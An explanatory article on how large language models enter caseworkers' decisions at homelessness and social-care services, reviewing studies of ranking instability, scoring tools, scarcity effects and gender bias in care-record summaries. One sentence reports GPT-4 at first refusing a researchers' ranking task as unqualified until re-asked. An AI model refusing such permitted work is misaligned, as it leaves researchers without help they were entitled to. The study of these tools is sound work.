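# Large language model advice in decisions by charities and agencies serving vulnerable people

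## How decisions about clients are made, and where model advice enters

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a written request. Human-service organisations, meaning the charities, council departments and public agencies that directly help people in need, have begun to use LLMs. Staff ask the models questions, have them condense case records and draft letters, and sometimes ask them who should get help first. LLM advice here means any model output that a caseworker or manager takes into account in a decision, whether or not it looks like advice. Caseworkers are the frontline employees and volunteers who assess clients, advise them or decide what help they get. Clients are the people who ask for or receive that help.

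Staff make four main kinds of decisions about clients. They decide whether a person is eligible for a service, who comes first when there isn't enough of it, what plan to make (such as a shared flat, a detox place or help with debts), and whether they must report a possible risk, such as a bruise on a child, to the authorities. Eligibility questions usually have a right answer in a rule book, but priority questions often have none because staff have to weigh one person's need against another's.

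### Discretion and scarcity

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, called the people who make such decisions street-level bureaucrats, a name researchers still use. He defined them as public service workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Discretion is the freedom to judge a case within or alongside the written rules. Lipsky thought it had limits, since senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories. But large caseloads and scarce resources push workers into their own routines and shortcuts, and he argued that together these effectively become the agency's policy. He wrote about public employees, but caseworkers at a charity that runs shelters with public money are in much the same position.

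If policy is the sum of many small judgements, a tool that shifts each of them slightly in the same direction changes policy without a vote or a directive. Unlike one caseworker's blind spot, which affects only her own clients, a flaw in a model can affect the clients of every caseworker who uses it.

Workers need shortcuts because resources are limited. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of the same book, Lipsky argued that demand for free public goods has no theoretical limit, so agencies must ration them. They can rarely charge money, so they make people wait, request more documents, ask degrading questions or fail to tell people what is on offer. In one of his examples, New York City tightened its welfare application process, which cut the acceptance rate for new cases at seven centres by 17 per cent. He counted information about a service as part of the service, which matters once caseworkers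 start asking a chatbot what a client can claim.

Housing is extremely scarce, so someone has to rank the households that need it. All Chicago, a non-profit that works on homelessness in the city, reports that Chicago's system assesses ten times as many households as it houses. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023), the Los Angeles homelessness authority said it needed 250 per cent more available permanent housing to move people quickly off the streets and out of shelters.

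### Coordinated entry and its questionnaire

In the United States, homeless households seek housing through coordinated entry, in which households in an area go through the same assessment and are ranked on a single list for scarce housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) requires it of every Continuum of Care, the local body that plans homeless services and receives federal money for them. HUD's stated aims are a more efficient crisis response and fairer, easier access, with priority for those most in need. It does not prescribe a particular tool. In a webinar on its 2017 rules, HUD said local bodies could use a standardised questionnaire, locally chosen factors, case conferencing (a meeting at which staff discuss clients one by one), or a mix of these, and told them to give households a way to appeal.

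Many areas chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire that the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released in 2013. By 2015 it was in use in at least 39 states, according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022), a brief for the National Alliance to End Homelessness. A caseworker reads out questions about housing history, health, drug use and safety, and awards points for the answers. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the scale for single adults, which runs from 0 to 17. The recommendation is no housing intervention for a score of 0 to 3, rapid re-housing (help with rent for a limited time) for 4 to 7, and permanent supportive housing (a lasting home with support services) for 8 or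 more.

One point can therefore decide whether someone gets a short subsidy or a lasting home, and the evidence that the points measure need is poor. Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, examined records of 1,495 people and found that total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Moses and Oliva note that a study of the youth version found the opposite. Petry, Hill and colleagues, who worked with records from 16 communities, warned that such administrative data cannot formally test validity, so the question is less settled than the tool's critics sometimes imply. The tool's consistency is also weak. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025) summarised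 a study of Utah's records from 2014 to 2022, which found that the questions had poor internal consistency as a measure of a single thing. Reassessments also matched the original scores less closely when a different worker carried them out.

Scores also differ by race. In data that Wilkey and colleagues pooled from three areas in Oregon, Washington and Virginia, the odds that a single adult of colour scored 8 or more were 0.76 times those of a white single adult (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 0.85). For families they found no significant difference overall. Part of the explanation is the content of the questions. White single adults were more likely to score on eight of the 16 groups of questions, and people of colour on only three. One group covers whether a broken relationship, or family or friends, caused the homelessness, and Wilkey and colleagues suggest that Black respondents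 may be less ready to blame people who share their experience of discrimination. Rehn (2026), in *Chronically Inaccurate?*, analysed 57,767 Utah records covering the VI-SPDAT and its longer relatives, and found lower scores for people of colour, men, older adults and veterans. Rehn also found that people who got no housing voucher were back in a shelter after a median of 28 days, compared with 841 days for people with rapid re-housing and 1,522 for those with permanent supportive housing. The vouchers were not assigned at random, so some of this very large gap may reflect who received them.

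OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. It complained, among other things, that some communities used the score alone to decide who got housing, though it had intended the score to be one input among several. Staff were relying too heavily on a rough score well before they were offered chatbots.

Unaided judgement is risky too. Moses and Oliva point out that before common assessments, a person's chance of housing could depend largely on which caseworker they got, and that bias goes unchecked where staff have neither training nor rules. Existing practice is therefore flawed with or without the questionnaire, and a fair test of an LLM would compare it with that practice.

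### What a language model produces, and what a risk score is

An LLM splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a probability for every token that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Chat products commonly select the token by a weighted draw, so they do not always choose the likeliest one. Suppose that after the words "This client is" a model gives "eligible" a probability of 0.7 and "not" a probability of 0.2. About two replies in ten will then continue with "not", and the rest of the reply will tend to agree with that word because each new token feeds into the next calculation. Two caseworkers who think they are asking the same question may also get different answers because the supplier updated the model in between, or because one of them mentioned the client's age.

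A predictive risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the chance of a future event. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT with such a score in 2020. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the score is calculated. Three models use county records to estimate the chance that, within 12 months, a client will go to jail, enter hospital for a behavioural health crisis, or make four or more emergency-room visits. The two medical measures count only care covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The county combines the three results into a score from 1 to 10. The same records give the same score, and an analyst can check a year later whether people with high scores went to jail or hospital more often. An LLM will also rate a client out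 of ten on request, but its rating is not an estimate of the chance of a defined event.

A clearly defined target did not remove the racial gap in Allegheny County. After the switch, more Black and white clients received services, but Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the disparity had narrowed. They attribute this partly to a back-up survey for clients with few records, which staff used about twice as often for white clients, and partly to eligibility factors such as veteran status. Client outcomes therefore depended on eligibility rules and staff practices as well as on the score.

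### One household, four entry points

Walter, an invented client, is 61, a household of one, and has slept in his car for most of two years. His path to housing roughly follows the stages that Cheng and colleagues describe for Allegheny County. Real paths look similar from the client's side. KERA News' *HUD wants to overhaul a homelessness response program* (2026) describes a mother in Fort Worth who called a helpline, reached a shelter's intake coordinator and later moved into an apartment with 18 months of rental assistance.

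Walter rings the helpline, and a caseworker establishes that he is homeless. She needs to know whether six weeks he spent in hospital last winter interrupt his record of homelessness, because a long enough record counts as chronic homelessness and can give him priority. She asks an LLM, so the model's advice enters the decision as an answer to a staff question. Suppose the model answers that the stay counts as a break when it does not. Walter's file will then show that he does not qualify, and nothing in it will look like a mistake.

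Such errors are more likely when the rules are changing, as they are now. HUD has been trying to shift Continuum of Care money from permanent housing towards transitional housing and treatment. KERA News reported that a federal judge blocked HUD's second attempt in August 2026. *Trump shifts homelessness grants toward treatment, enforcement* (Sequeira, 2026) described a new proposal that HUD published on 11 September. A model trained on older text, with no current document to draw on, can produce last year's rule in fluent prose.

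The assessment comes next, and the file grows to include the interview, shelter notes and a letter from the hospital. A supervisor with twenty clients to discuss in an hour reads a short LLM summary of each. One summary might describe Walter as a man with a heart condition who has fallen twice this year and struggles with his medication. Another might describe him as a man who lives in his vehicle, manages his medication with some difficulty and keeps in touch with his daughter. Both could be accurate, and neither recommends anything, but the first makes his case sound much more urgent.

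There is evidence that models vary their wording in this way. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes work by Sam Rickman, who had models summarise real care notes twice, changing only the client's gender. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men, and it more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Rickman measured the language of the summaries, not the decisions that followed. But access to social care in England depends on perceived need, so a social worker who relied on the milder summary could well offer less care. Likewise, a supervisor who relied on a summary that omitted a bruise would not know to report it.

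When a flat falls vacant, the provider asks for a name from the waiting list. Staff could paste the profiles of Walter and nine others into the model and ask whom to refer. A ranking is the most open form of advice, and researchers have tested models on similar tasks. How much a ranking could affect the referral depends on local rules. Cheng and colleagues note that strict eligibility criteria in Allegheny County leave workers little power to change a client's place on the list. Workers have more discretion in areas that decide by case conference.

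Model advice enters last through drafting. If Walter gets the referral, an LLM may write the first version of his support plan and of the letter that tells him about the offer. If the draft plan proposes shared housing, a busy caseworker may correct the details without reconsidering that choice. Letters also matter before the referral. Allegheny County takes clients off the waiting list if staff cannot reach them for an update every 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. Walter, in his car, is in neither, so if he cannot understand a letter asking him to confirm he still wants housing, he may lose his place without anyone deciding that he should.

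### Two ways to go wrong with advice

Over-reliance, which researchers also call automation bias, means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. If a model answers yes-or-no eligibility questions correctly in 80 cases out of 100, a caseworker who always follows it over-relies in 20 cases, and one who always rejects it under-relies in 80. How often staff agree with a model is therefore a poor guide to how well they use it. To use it well, caseworkers need to tell its wrong answers from its correct ones, which requires either knowledge that the model lacks or time to check.

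Both terms make sense only if there is a right answer. There is one about Walter's hospital stay, but there may not be one about his place on the list. Agreement with the VI-SPDAT is a weak standard, given its record, and using agreement with experienced caseworkers as the standard brings in whatever biases they have. Summaries are also harder for a supervisor to correct than recommendations, because she may not know what a summary has left out.

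### How common the use is

LSE stated in August 2025 that over half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, which is the broadest figure available. LSE gave no breakdown by task and said it was unclear which models councils were using. The figure also doesn't distinguish small pilots from council-wide use.

The evidence for charities is thinner. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI and technology leaders between March and May 2025 for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*. They found that organisations used AI mainly for internal operations and data analysis, and that uses central to their missions existed only as pilots with extensive human oversight. Eleven of the 15 worked for environmental organisations, and the study's definition of AI was much broader than LLMs, so the findings are at best weak evidence about LLM use in a homelessness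 charity.

Homeless Link, the membership body for homelessness organisations in England, reports that Providence Row, a London charity, encourages staff to use ChatGPT for emails, project planning, job descriptions and interview questions. Mistakes in these office tasks will seldom change what happens to a particular client. Homeless Link also describes a tool that turns recordings of social workers' sessions into notes for the case file, and quotes a social worker who had finished a write-up and an assessment form with its help. Producing these notes is casework, even if a manager buys the tool to cut paperwork, because the next person to decide about the client will read them.

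## Tests of models asked to rank people for housing

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested models' rankings by asking for them twice, using real client records. Theirs is probably the closest test so far of an LLM drawing up a coordinated entry list. The records were assessments from St. Louis, Missouri, made between 2021 and 2024 and covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Each household had answered the version of the VI-SPDAT for its group, with 35 questions for single adults and 54 for families. The records also included a second official score, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, which draws on illnesses, emergency-room visits and housing history. The researchers gave the models the households' answers but not their scores.

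### From pairs to a list

Language models rank long lists unreliably, so the researchers asked for one choice at a time. In each request, they described two households and told the model to give one of them transitional housing (a longer stay with help from a case manager) and the other emergency shelter. Comparing all possible pairs of single adults would have taken 52,650 requests, so the researchers included each pair with a probability of 0.4, which gave about 21,000 pairs of single adults and 97,000 pairs of families.

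A method called Rank Centrality turned these choices into a ranking. It scores each household by the share of time an imaginary walker would spend there if the walker kept moving from one household to another that the model preferred. Households that beat many others tend to score higher, and a win over a strong household counts for more than a win over a weak one. The method produces a complete ranking even from contradictory choices, so the ranking doesn't show that the model's choices were consistent. A busy caseworker would probably use a less careful procedure and paste in all the profiles at once.

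The two models were Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek. Both were small enough to run on the researchers' own computers, so the client records never went to an outside company. Each model ranked each group twice.

### How far two runs agreed

Spearman's rho measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. With n households, and d as the number of places a household moves between the two lists, the formula is

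rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² - 1))

Suppose run 1 puts five households in the order A B C D E and run 2 puts them in the order C A E B D. A and D each move one place, while B, C and E each move two. The squares of these moves add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 14, so rho = 1 - 6(14)/120 = 0.3. If there are two homes to give, A and B get them under run 1, and C and A get them under run 2. B loses a home to C even though neither household's circumstances have changed.

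The table shows the rho values that Pokharel and colleagues reported, with one value per run in the last two columns. Five of the six values from St. Louis were below 0.3.

| Group | Llama, run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 with run 2 | Llama with VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | -0.18, -0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | -0.07, -0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
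| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | -0.15, -0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

DeepSeek's two lists of young people had no detectable relation to each other (95 per cent confidence interval -0.06 to 0.11). Its lists of single adults agreed most closely, but even with a rho of 0.48, positions vary a lot between lists near the cut-off, where a difference of a few places determines who gets a home.

The researchers then looked for the answers that most influenced each ranking. For single adults, sleeping in a car, as Walter does, pushed Llama's ranking slightly one way in the first run and slightly the other way in the second. Blank answers were among the strongest influences for families and young people, although a blank may mean only that the client was tired or the interviewer was rushed. Some of this instability could come from the analysis, which had to estimate the effects of many possible answers using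 data from a few hundred households.

### Official scores and actual placements

Neither model came close to reproducing the VI-SPDAT order. Agreement with the Risk/Medical Frailty Score was no better, at -0.03 to 0.16. The evidence that VI-SPDAT points measure need is poor, so a model's ranking could differ from the VI-SPDAT order and still be right. But when a model's own rankings hardly agree with one another, they can't agree strongly with any other ranking, so instability explains part of these low figures.

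Llama's correlation with the VI-SPDAT was negative in all six rankings. Instability doesn't explain this, because random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, not consistently below it. Llama seems to have had a weak but persistent preference for households with lower vulnerability scores.

Pokharel and colleagues also compared the rankings with what caseworkers did. Rapid re-housing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing went to 68 of the single adults, 116 of the families and 103 of the young people. The comparison used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that got such help above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored about 0.69, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek 0.52 and 0.51. For families and young people, every ranking was close to guessing, including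 those based on the official scores (0.51 to 0.57 across the two groups).

The VI-SPDAT had an advantage in this comparison because caseworkers were supposed to take it into account. Its lead over Llama is also uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap (0.62 to 0.76 for the VI-SPDAT, 0.55 to 0.70 for Llama's better run). Placements depend heavily on which homes are free, so even a very good ranking of need might predict them badly. Llama's rankings of single adults had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT's but still predicted placements better than guessing. Perhaps they reflected something that caseworkers consider and the VI-SPDAT doesn't score, but 68 placements are too few to tell.

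### Vulnerable households or good outcomes

Llama's preference for lower scores may have a simple explanation. The request asked which household should get transitional housing, and the researchers treated the answer as a judgement about which was more vulnerable. Those are different questions. A vulnerability-oriented choice gives the scarce place to the household in greater need. An outcome-oriented choice, as the study defines it, gives the place to the household with the lower risk of becoming homeless again. Homeless services in the United States officially put vulnerability first, whereas doctors sorting patients in an emergency often favour those whom treatment will help most. (A low-risk household isn't always the one that gains most from help, so the study's label fits the medical principle only loosely.)

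A second experiment in *Street-Level AI* tested which principle larger models follow. It used ten pairs of household profiles that Kube and colleagues had earlier shown to lay people. Because the profiles were already public, the researchers could also send them to commercial models. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Some versions added a risk score that rated each household's chance of returning to homelessness within two years as low, medium or high. Each model judged each pair ten times in each version. GPT-4 at first declined on the ground that it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it chose.

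When the models saw only the profiles, they usually made the same choice each time they saw a particular pair, but they favoured the vulnerable household in some pairs and the low-risk one in others, much as the lay people had done. When they saw only the risk scores, each model followed one principle. Seven of the eight favoured the low-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it in only about 6 per cent of its decisions. When the models saw both profiles and scores, most moved towards the principle they had followed with the scores alone.

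These larger models were therefore more consistent than the small ones, at least on short profiles, but most of them tended to go against official policy when given a forecast. If a caseworker adds a risk score to her request, the model may apply a different principle, and she won't be able to tell from the name it returns. The test used only ten pairs, and these public profiles may have been in the models' training data.

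### Weak points of the ranking test

Low agreement between two runs could come from the sampling of pairs as well as from the model. *Street-Level AI* doesn't state whether both runs compared the same pairs. *Can LLMs Rank?*, a follow-up by the same team (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), drew a fresh sample for each run on the same St. Louis records, so the earlier study may well have done the same.

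In the follow-up, the researchers tested how much the choice of pairs can affect the ranking. They simulated choices among 30 households, kept those choices fixed, and ranked the households from different samples of the pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. (In the example with households A to E, six pairs keep their order and four reverse, so tau is 0.2.) Rankings from two samples of 20 per cent of the pairs had a tau of only about 0.55. The rankings agreed perfectly only when they used every pair.

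However, sampling probably isn't the main reason for the low figures in St. Louis. Sampling 20 per cent of the pairs in a group of 30 households gives each household about six comparisons, whereas each St. Louis single adult had about 130 and each family about 280. With that many comparisons, a model with stable preferences would have produced similar lists from different samples.

The order in which a request presents the two households may matter more. Language models often favour an option because of its position. This bias looks like random noise if the order varies, and if the order stays fixed, it can make a ranking look stable only because the positions didn't change. The follow-up randomised the order, but *Street-Level AI* doesn't report how it handled the problem. DeepSeek's replies were also so wordy that the researchers used a second language model to extract its choices, which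 was another possible source of error.

The follow-up added a test of whether a model's choices within a single run contradict one another. If the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking can fit all three choices, a pattern called a circular triad. The coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta), is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by the largest number possible. Five households can form at most five circular triads, so a run with two of them has a ζ of 1 - 2/5 = 0.6.

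Pokharel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 3, a newer DeepSeek model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and added a set of emergency-room records. Llama contradicted itself least on all four sets of records. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, but it contradicted itself most on three of them. An organisation that ran only one of these tests could therefore choose the wrong model for its purpose. Neither test detects unfairness, because a model that always ranked women last would pass both.

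In the follow-up, the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the list of households grew. The researchers concluded that the models' errors don't cluster among households of similar priority the way standard theory assumes. But they varied the length of the list by drawing random subsets of the same households. Three households drawn from a random subset are three random households from the full list, so the share would have stayed level on average whatever pattern the errors followed.

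The most serious limitation is that the models were old and small. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the St. Louis ranking test with the large models of 2026. Even the June 2026 follow-up used small models from earlier years. The values of 0.03 to 0.48 come from two small models, one form of request and one city, so a caseworker can't use them to judge how stable a current commercial model's answer would be.

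Newer models may well give the same answer more reliably when asked again, as the larger models did on the ten pairs, but that wouldn't make them follow local policy. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark in which models distribute resources in a simulated society, found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it allocated them. Many models favoured efficiency over fairness, and limits on reply length and attempts at persuasion changed their allocations. Pokharel (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, announced a test of whether a committee of models would make more consistent decisions. Combining models should reduce random variation, but it wouldn't remove any preference they share.

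### The record of human caseworkers

The instability of LLM advice is a stronger objection to using it if caseworkers are more consistent. An earlier study of St. Louis suggests that they were, though it tested them differently. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2024) used records of 12,715 households that entered the system between 2007 and 2014, before the city had a formula for priority. They trained statistical models, not LLMs, to predict which service caseworkers had given a household, based on 34 facts about it.

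Simple decision trees, with at most four levels of yes-or-no questions, predicted who got transitional housing with an AUC of 0.87 and who got emergency shelter with an AUC of 0.76. One rule assigned transitional housing to households headed by men with monthly incomes of up to $666.50 if they had called the hotline before or were under 23. A more complex model reached AUCs of 0.94 for transitional housing and 0.95 for emergency shelter. The researchers concluded that caseworkers had been consistent even where the simple trees failed to predict their decisions.

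The researchers treated the roughly one-quarter of decisions that departed from the simple rules as uses of discretion. They examined 688 households that got transitional housing when the rules predicted shelter, and 749 that got shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing. Both groups were less vulnerable than a random selection of households for which the rules predicted the same service. The households that moved up to transitional housing also stood to gain more than a random selection, while those that moved down to shelter did not stand to lose significantly more. This suggests that caseworkers could spot who would benefit, although the gains are estimates from another statistical model and nobody observed what would have happened otherwise.

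The 0.94 from *Discretionary Trees* should not be compared with Llama's 0.62, because the statistical models were trained on thousands of the caseworkers' own decisions, whereas Llama was given no examples and was tested on different clients from a later period. Some of the predictability may also come from eligibility rules, since a men's hostel will take men whoever makes the decision. Predictable decisions can also be unfair. The simple rules generally put men ahead for transitional housing, and Pokharel and colleagues could only suggest that illness or addiction might explain this.

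Caseworkers' decisions also vary with factors unrelated to the client. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats departures from the rules as a limited budget. A caseworker with one exception left and two decisions to make should use it now only if the gain is larger than she can expect from the next case. Caseworkers give up less by making an exception when places open up, and in the St. Louis records they did shift their exceptions towards services that clients had recently left. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules might explain the calendar pattern. Even so, two similar clients could get different answers because they arrived on different days.

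It is still unknown how much worse a rho of 0.25 is than human practice. Measuring this would require giving the same St. Louis files to several caseworkers, and to the same caseworkers twice.

### When the experts disagree

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the United Nations University, tested choices between policies, such as how to spend an emergency housing fund, so its results are not direct evidence about ranking clients. It also measured how far human experts agreed with one another. Each of its 170 scenarios offered four policies. Forty scenarios were set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, and ten had no location.

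Apart from the smallest, the six models agreed on the best policy about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and they justified their choices in similar language. Their full rankings matched less well, with Kendall's tau between 0.31 and 0.65. Models that gave similar explanations therefore had different priorities, so a manager who judged a model by its reasoning could easily miss how it would rank the options.

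Two experts from each city except Macau then ranked the policies in ten local scenarios. GPT-4.1 shared an expert's first choice in 50 per cent of cases in Barcelona, 55 per cent in Johannesburg and 50 per cent in South Bend, where random choice would give 25 per cent. The two experts agreed with each other in 50, 50 and 20 per cent of cases respectively. On the scenarios without a location, experts from different cities agreed only a third of the time. With ten scenarios per comparison, one changed answer moves a figure by several points, so the benchmark can't show that GPT-4.1 matches the experts. The disagreement among experts also shows that one expert's opinion is an unreliable standard for judging answers about priorities.

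When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, the model tended to choose policies that protect life and health, while the experts more often chose those that build relationships or increase people's control over their own lives. In a South Bend scenario about people living in vehicles, GPT-4.1 preferred a supervised car park, which would make someone like Walter safer, while the expert preferred grants to create permanent rooms, which would house him. GPT-4.1 had written most of the scenarios it was judging. Le Coz and colleagues argue that choosing among options is a separate task from writing them, but the wording could still have suited the model's preferences.

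They also ran a computer simulation of Barcelona, in which GPT-4.1's policies met homeless people's needs slightly better than the expert's. This is weak evidence because the simulation covered three scenarios and used another language model to decide how each policy would change the simulated people's behaviour.

### Accuracy under scarcity

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that when there is very little to give out, greater accuracy widens the gap between groups. This would apply even to a future model that ranked people reliably and in line with policy. In their mathematical model, two groups' average risk scores differ by Δ. The system selects everyone above a cut-off t, and its accuracy ρ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a perfect ordering). When few people can be selected, the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to exp(t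 × ρ × Δ). Scarcity raises t, so scarcity and accuracy each increase the other's effect on the gap.

If two groups have normally distributed risk with averages half a standard deviation apart, a perfectly accurate ranking with a cut-off at the lower group's average selects 69 per cent of the higher group and 50 per cent of the lower, a ratio of about 1.4. Raising the cut-off by two standard deviations reduces the shares to 6.7 and 2.3 per cent, a ratio of 2.9. At the same high cut-off, a very noisy ranking with an accuracy of 0.2 selects 2.9 and 2.3 per cent, a ratio of about 1.3, so the lower group makes up more of those selected than under the accurate ranking.

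One test by Moon and colleagues used risk scores derived from an LLM. A small Llama model read 37,201 case notes on 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency and marked whether each note recorded progress towards the family's goals. Families with a larger share of notes without progress got higher risk scores. If only 5 per cent of families could be selected, the system would have selected 9.1 per cent of those in the inner city and 3.2 per cent of those further out. The researchers then made the scores less accurate by adding random noise, and the gap shrank. Enough noise would even out the selection rates of any two groups, so this result illustrates their formula more than it confirms it.

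Whether a wider gap is unjust depends on where it comes from. If inner-city families really need more help, a policy that puts need first should select more of them. The case that a gap is unjust is stronger when the gap comes from how need is measured, as the racial gap in single adults' VI-SPDAT scores partly does. A model that reproduced those scores would pass a test of agreement with them and, when few homes are available, give the homes disproportionately to white clients.

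Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could place cases in broad priority bands and draw lots within each band, or increase the supply of housing. A lottery would give everyone in a band the same known chance, and staff could explain it to a client who missed out. Llama's lists in St. Louis also varied partly at random, but some of that randomness depended on which questions a client had left blank.

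## Tests of models that summarise case records or find services

A summary can put one client above another, as a ranking does, even though it compares no one, because the person who decides may know the client only through the summary.

### How a summary steers a decision

Nelson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing LLM-Based Support for Homelessness Caseworkers*, interviewed staff at a non-profit where a caseworker may see up to 60 walk-in clients in a day. Caseworkers there had time to read at most five of the latest notes on each client. The organisation held 63,485 notes on 1,691 clients, an average of about 38 per client. An LLM summary would therefore mostly replace a glance at recent notes rather than a careful reading of the file.

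One caseworker told Nelson and colleagues that a summary could stop staff from recommending a service that had already failed a client. This is a good argument for summaries. Suppose a two-year-old note records that a client left a shared flat after a week because he couldn't sleep near strangers. A caseworker who reads only the latest notes will miss it and may offer him another shared flat. A model that processes the whole file could include the note in its summary.

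But a 100-word summary can't include everything in 38 notes. The model's selection determines which facts the caseworker can consider, and its wording influences how serious they seem, as in the two accounts of Walter's health. After reading a fluent summary of the whole file, a caseworker may believe that she knows the case, whereas if she had read only five of the notes, she would know that she hadn't read the other 33.

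The client might be able to point out the gap but may never see the summary. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that asylum seekers in the UK can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary that the decision-maker reads. The order of reading may matter too. Caseworkers at the UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults, read a model's summary before the evidence, according to Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026). Such uses will probably spread. The government's first guidance on AI in social care in England lists summarising case notes and searching complex case histories as possible uses, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social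 care* (2026).

Summaries are difficult to test against a correct version because caseworkers disagree about what they should contain. Nelson and colleagues asked five caseworkers to write summaries as examples for a model to learn from. One preferred to know as much history as possible, so that clients wouldn't have to retell traumatic events. Another focused on what the client needed that day and thought it unfair to judge someone by a problem from months ago.

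### The same care record with a different gender

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, compared two summaries of the same person, so he didn't need a correct summary to judge them against. LSE based its warning about women's care needs on this study. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written between 2010 and 2020, from the records of a London council. He kept texts of 200 to 500 words and excluded any that mentioned domestic violence or that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those with a history of mastectomy.

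Llama 3 then corrected the spelling and produced a second version of each text with the person's gender switched. Software checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and of words in each sentence, apart from words such as "man" and "woman". This left 617 pairs of texts, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The people described had an average age of 82.5.

Four models summarised every text: a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each worked with six different length limits. The total was 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press release gives 29,616 pairs, which appears to mistake summaries for pairs.)

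The test applies a principle called counterfactual fairness. Let A be the client's gender, X everything else in the record and Ŷ the model's output. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output y,

P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | A = a, X = x)

Under this definition, changing only the gender must not change how likely the model is to produce any given output. Models choose words partly at random, so a single pair of different summaries proves little about these probabilities. Rickman therefore counted words across thousands of summaries and adjusted his statistical tests for the large number of words he compared.

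Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, against 478 for men), often to say that a woman was coping despite her impairments. Gemma also tended to begin summaries about women by describing the document, and summaries about men by describing the man. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women in individual words, in themes such as physical and mental health, or in how positive the language was.

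In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the needs of an 84-year-old who lived alone. The summary for a man listed a complicated medical history, poor mobility and no care package, while the one for a woman described her as independent despite her limitations and able to look after her own personal care. In another pair, the man's summary described a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications after her fall.

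Gemma might have added illnesses that weren't in the records to the men's summaries, or left real ones out of the women's. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that didn't appear in the original texts. He found 18 such additions across the four models, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, and concluded that the differences in Gemma's summaries came mainly from omissions in the women's. A council that checked Gemma's summaries only for made-up facts would have found almost nothing wrong.

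The average differences were modest. In Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender, "complex" appeared about 4.5 times per 100 summaries of men and 2.8 times per 100 summaries of women. Words about physical health were 5 per cent more frequent for men, and words about mental health were 8 per cent more frequent. Many pairs of summaries may therefore have differed very little, while a few, like those above, differed enough to suggest different levels of need. The direction of the bias also varied between models. BART used "disabled" 18 times for women and never for men, so a council can't assume that every biased model will understate women's needs.

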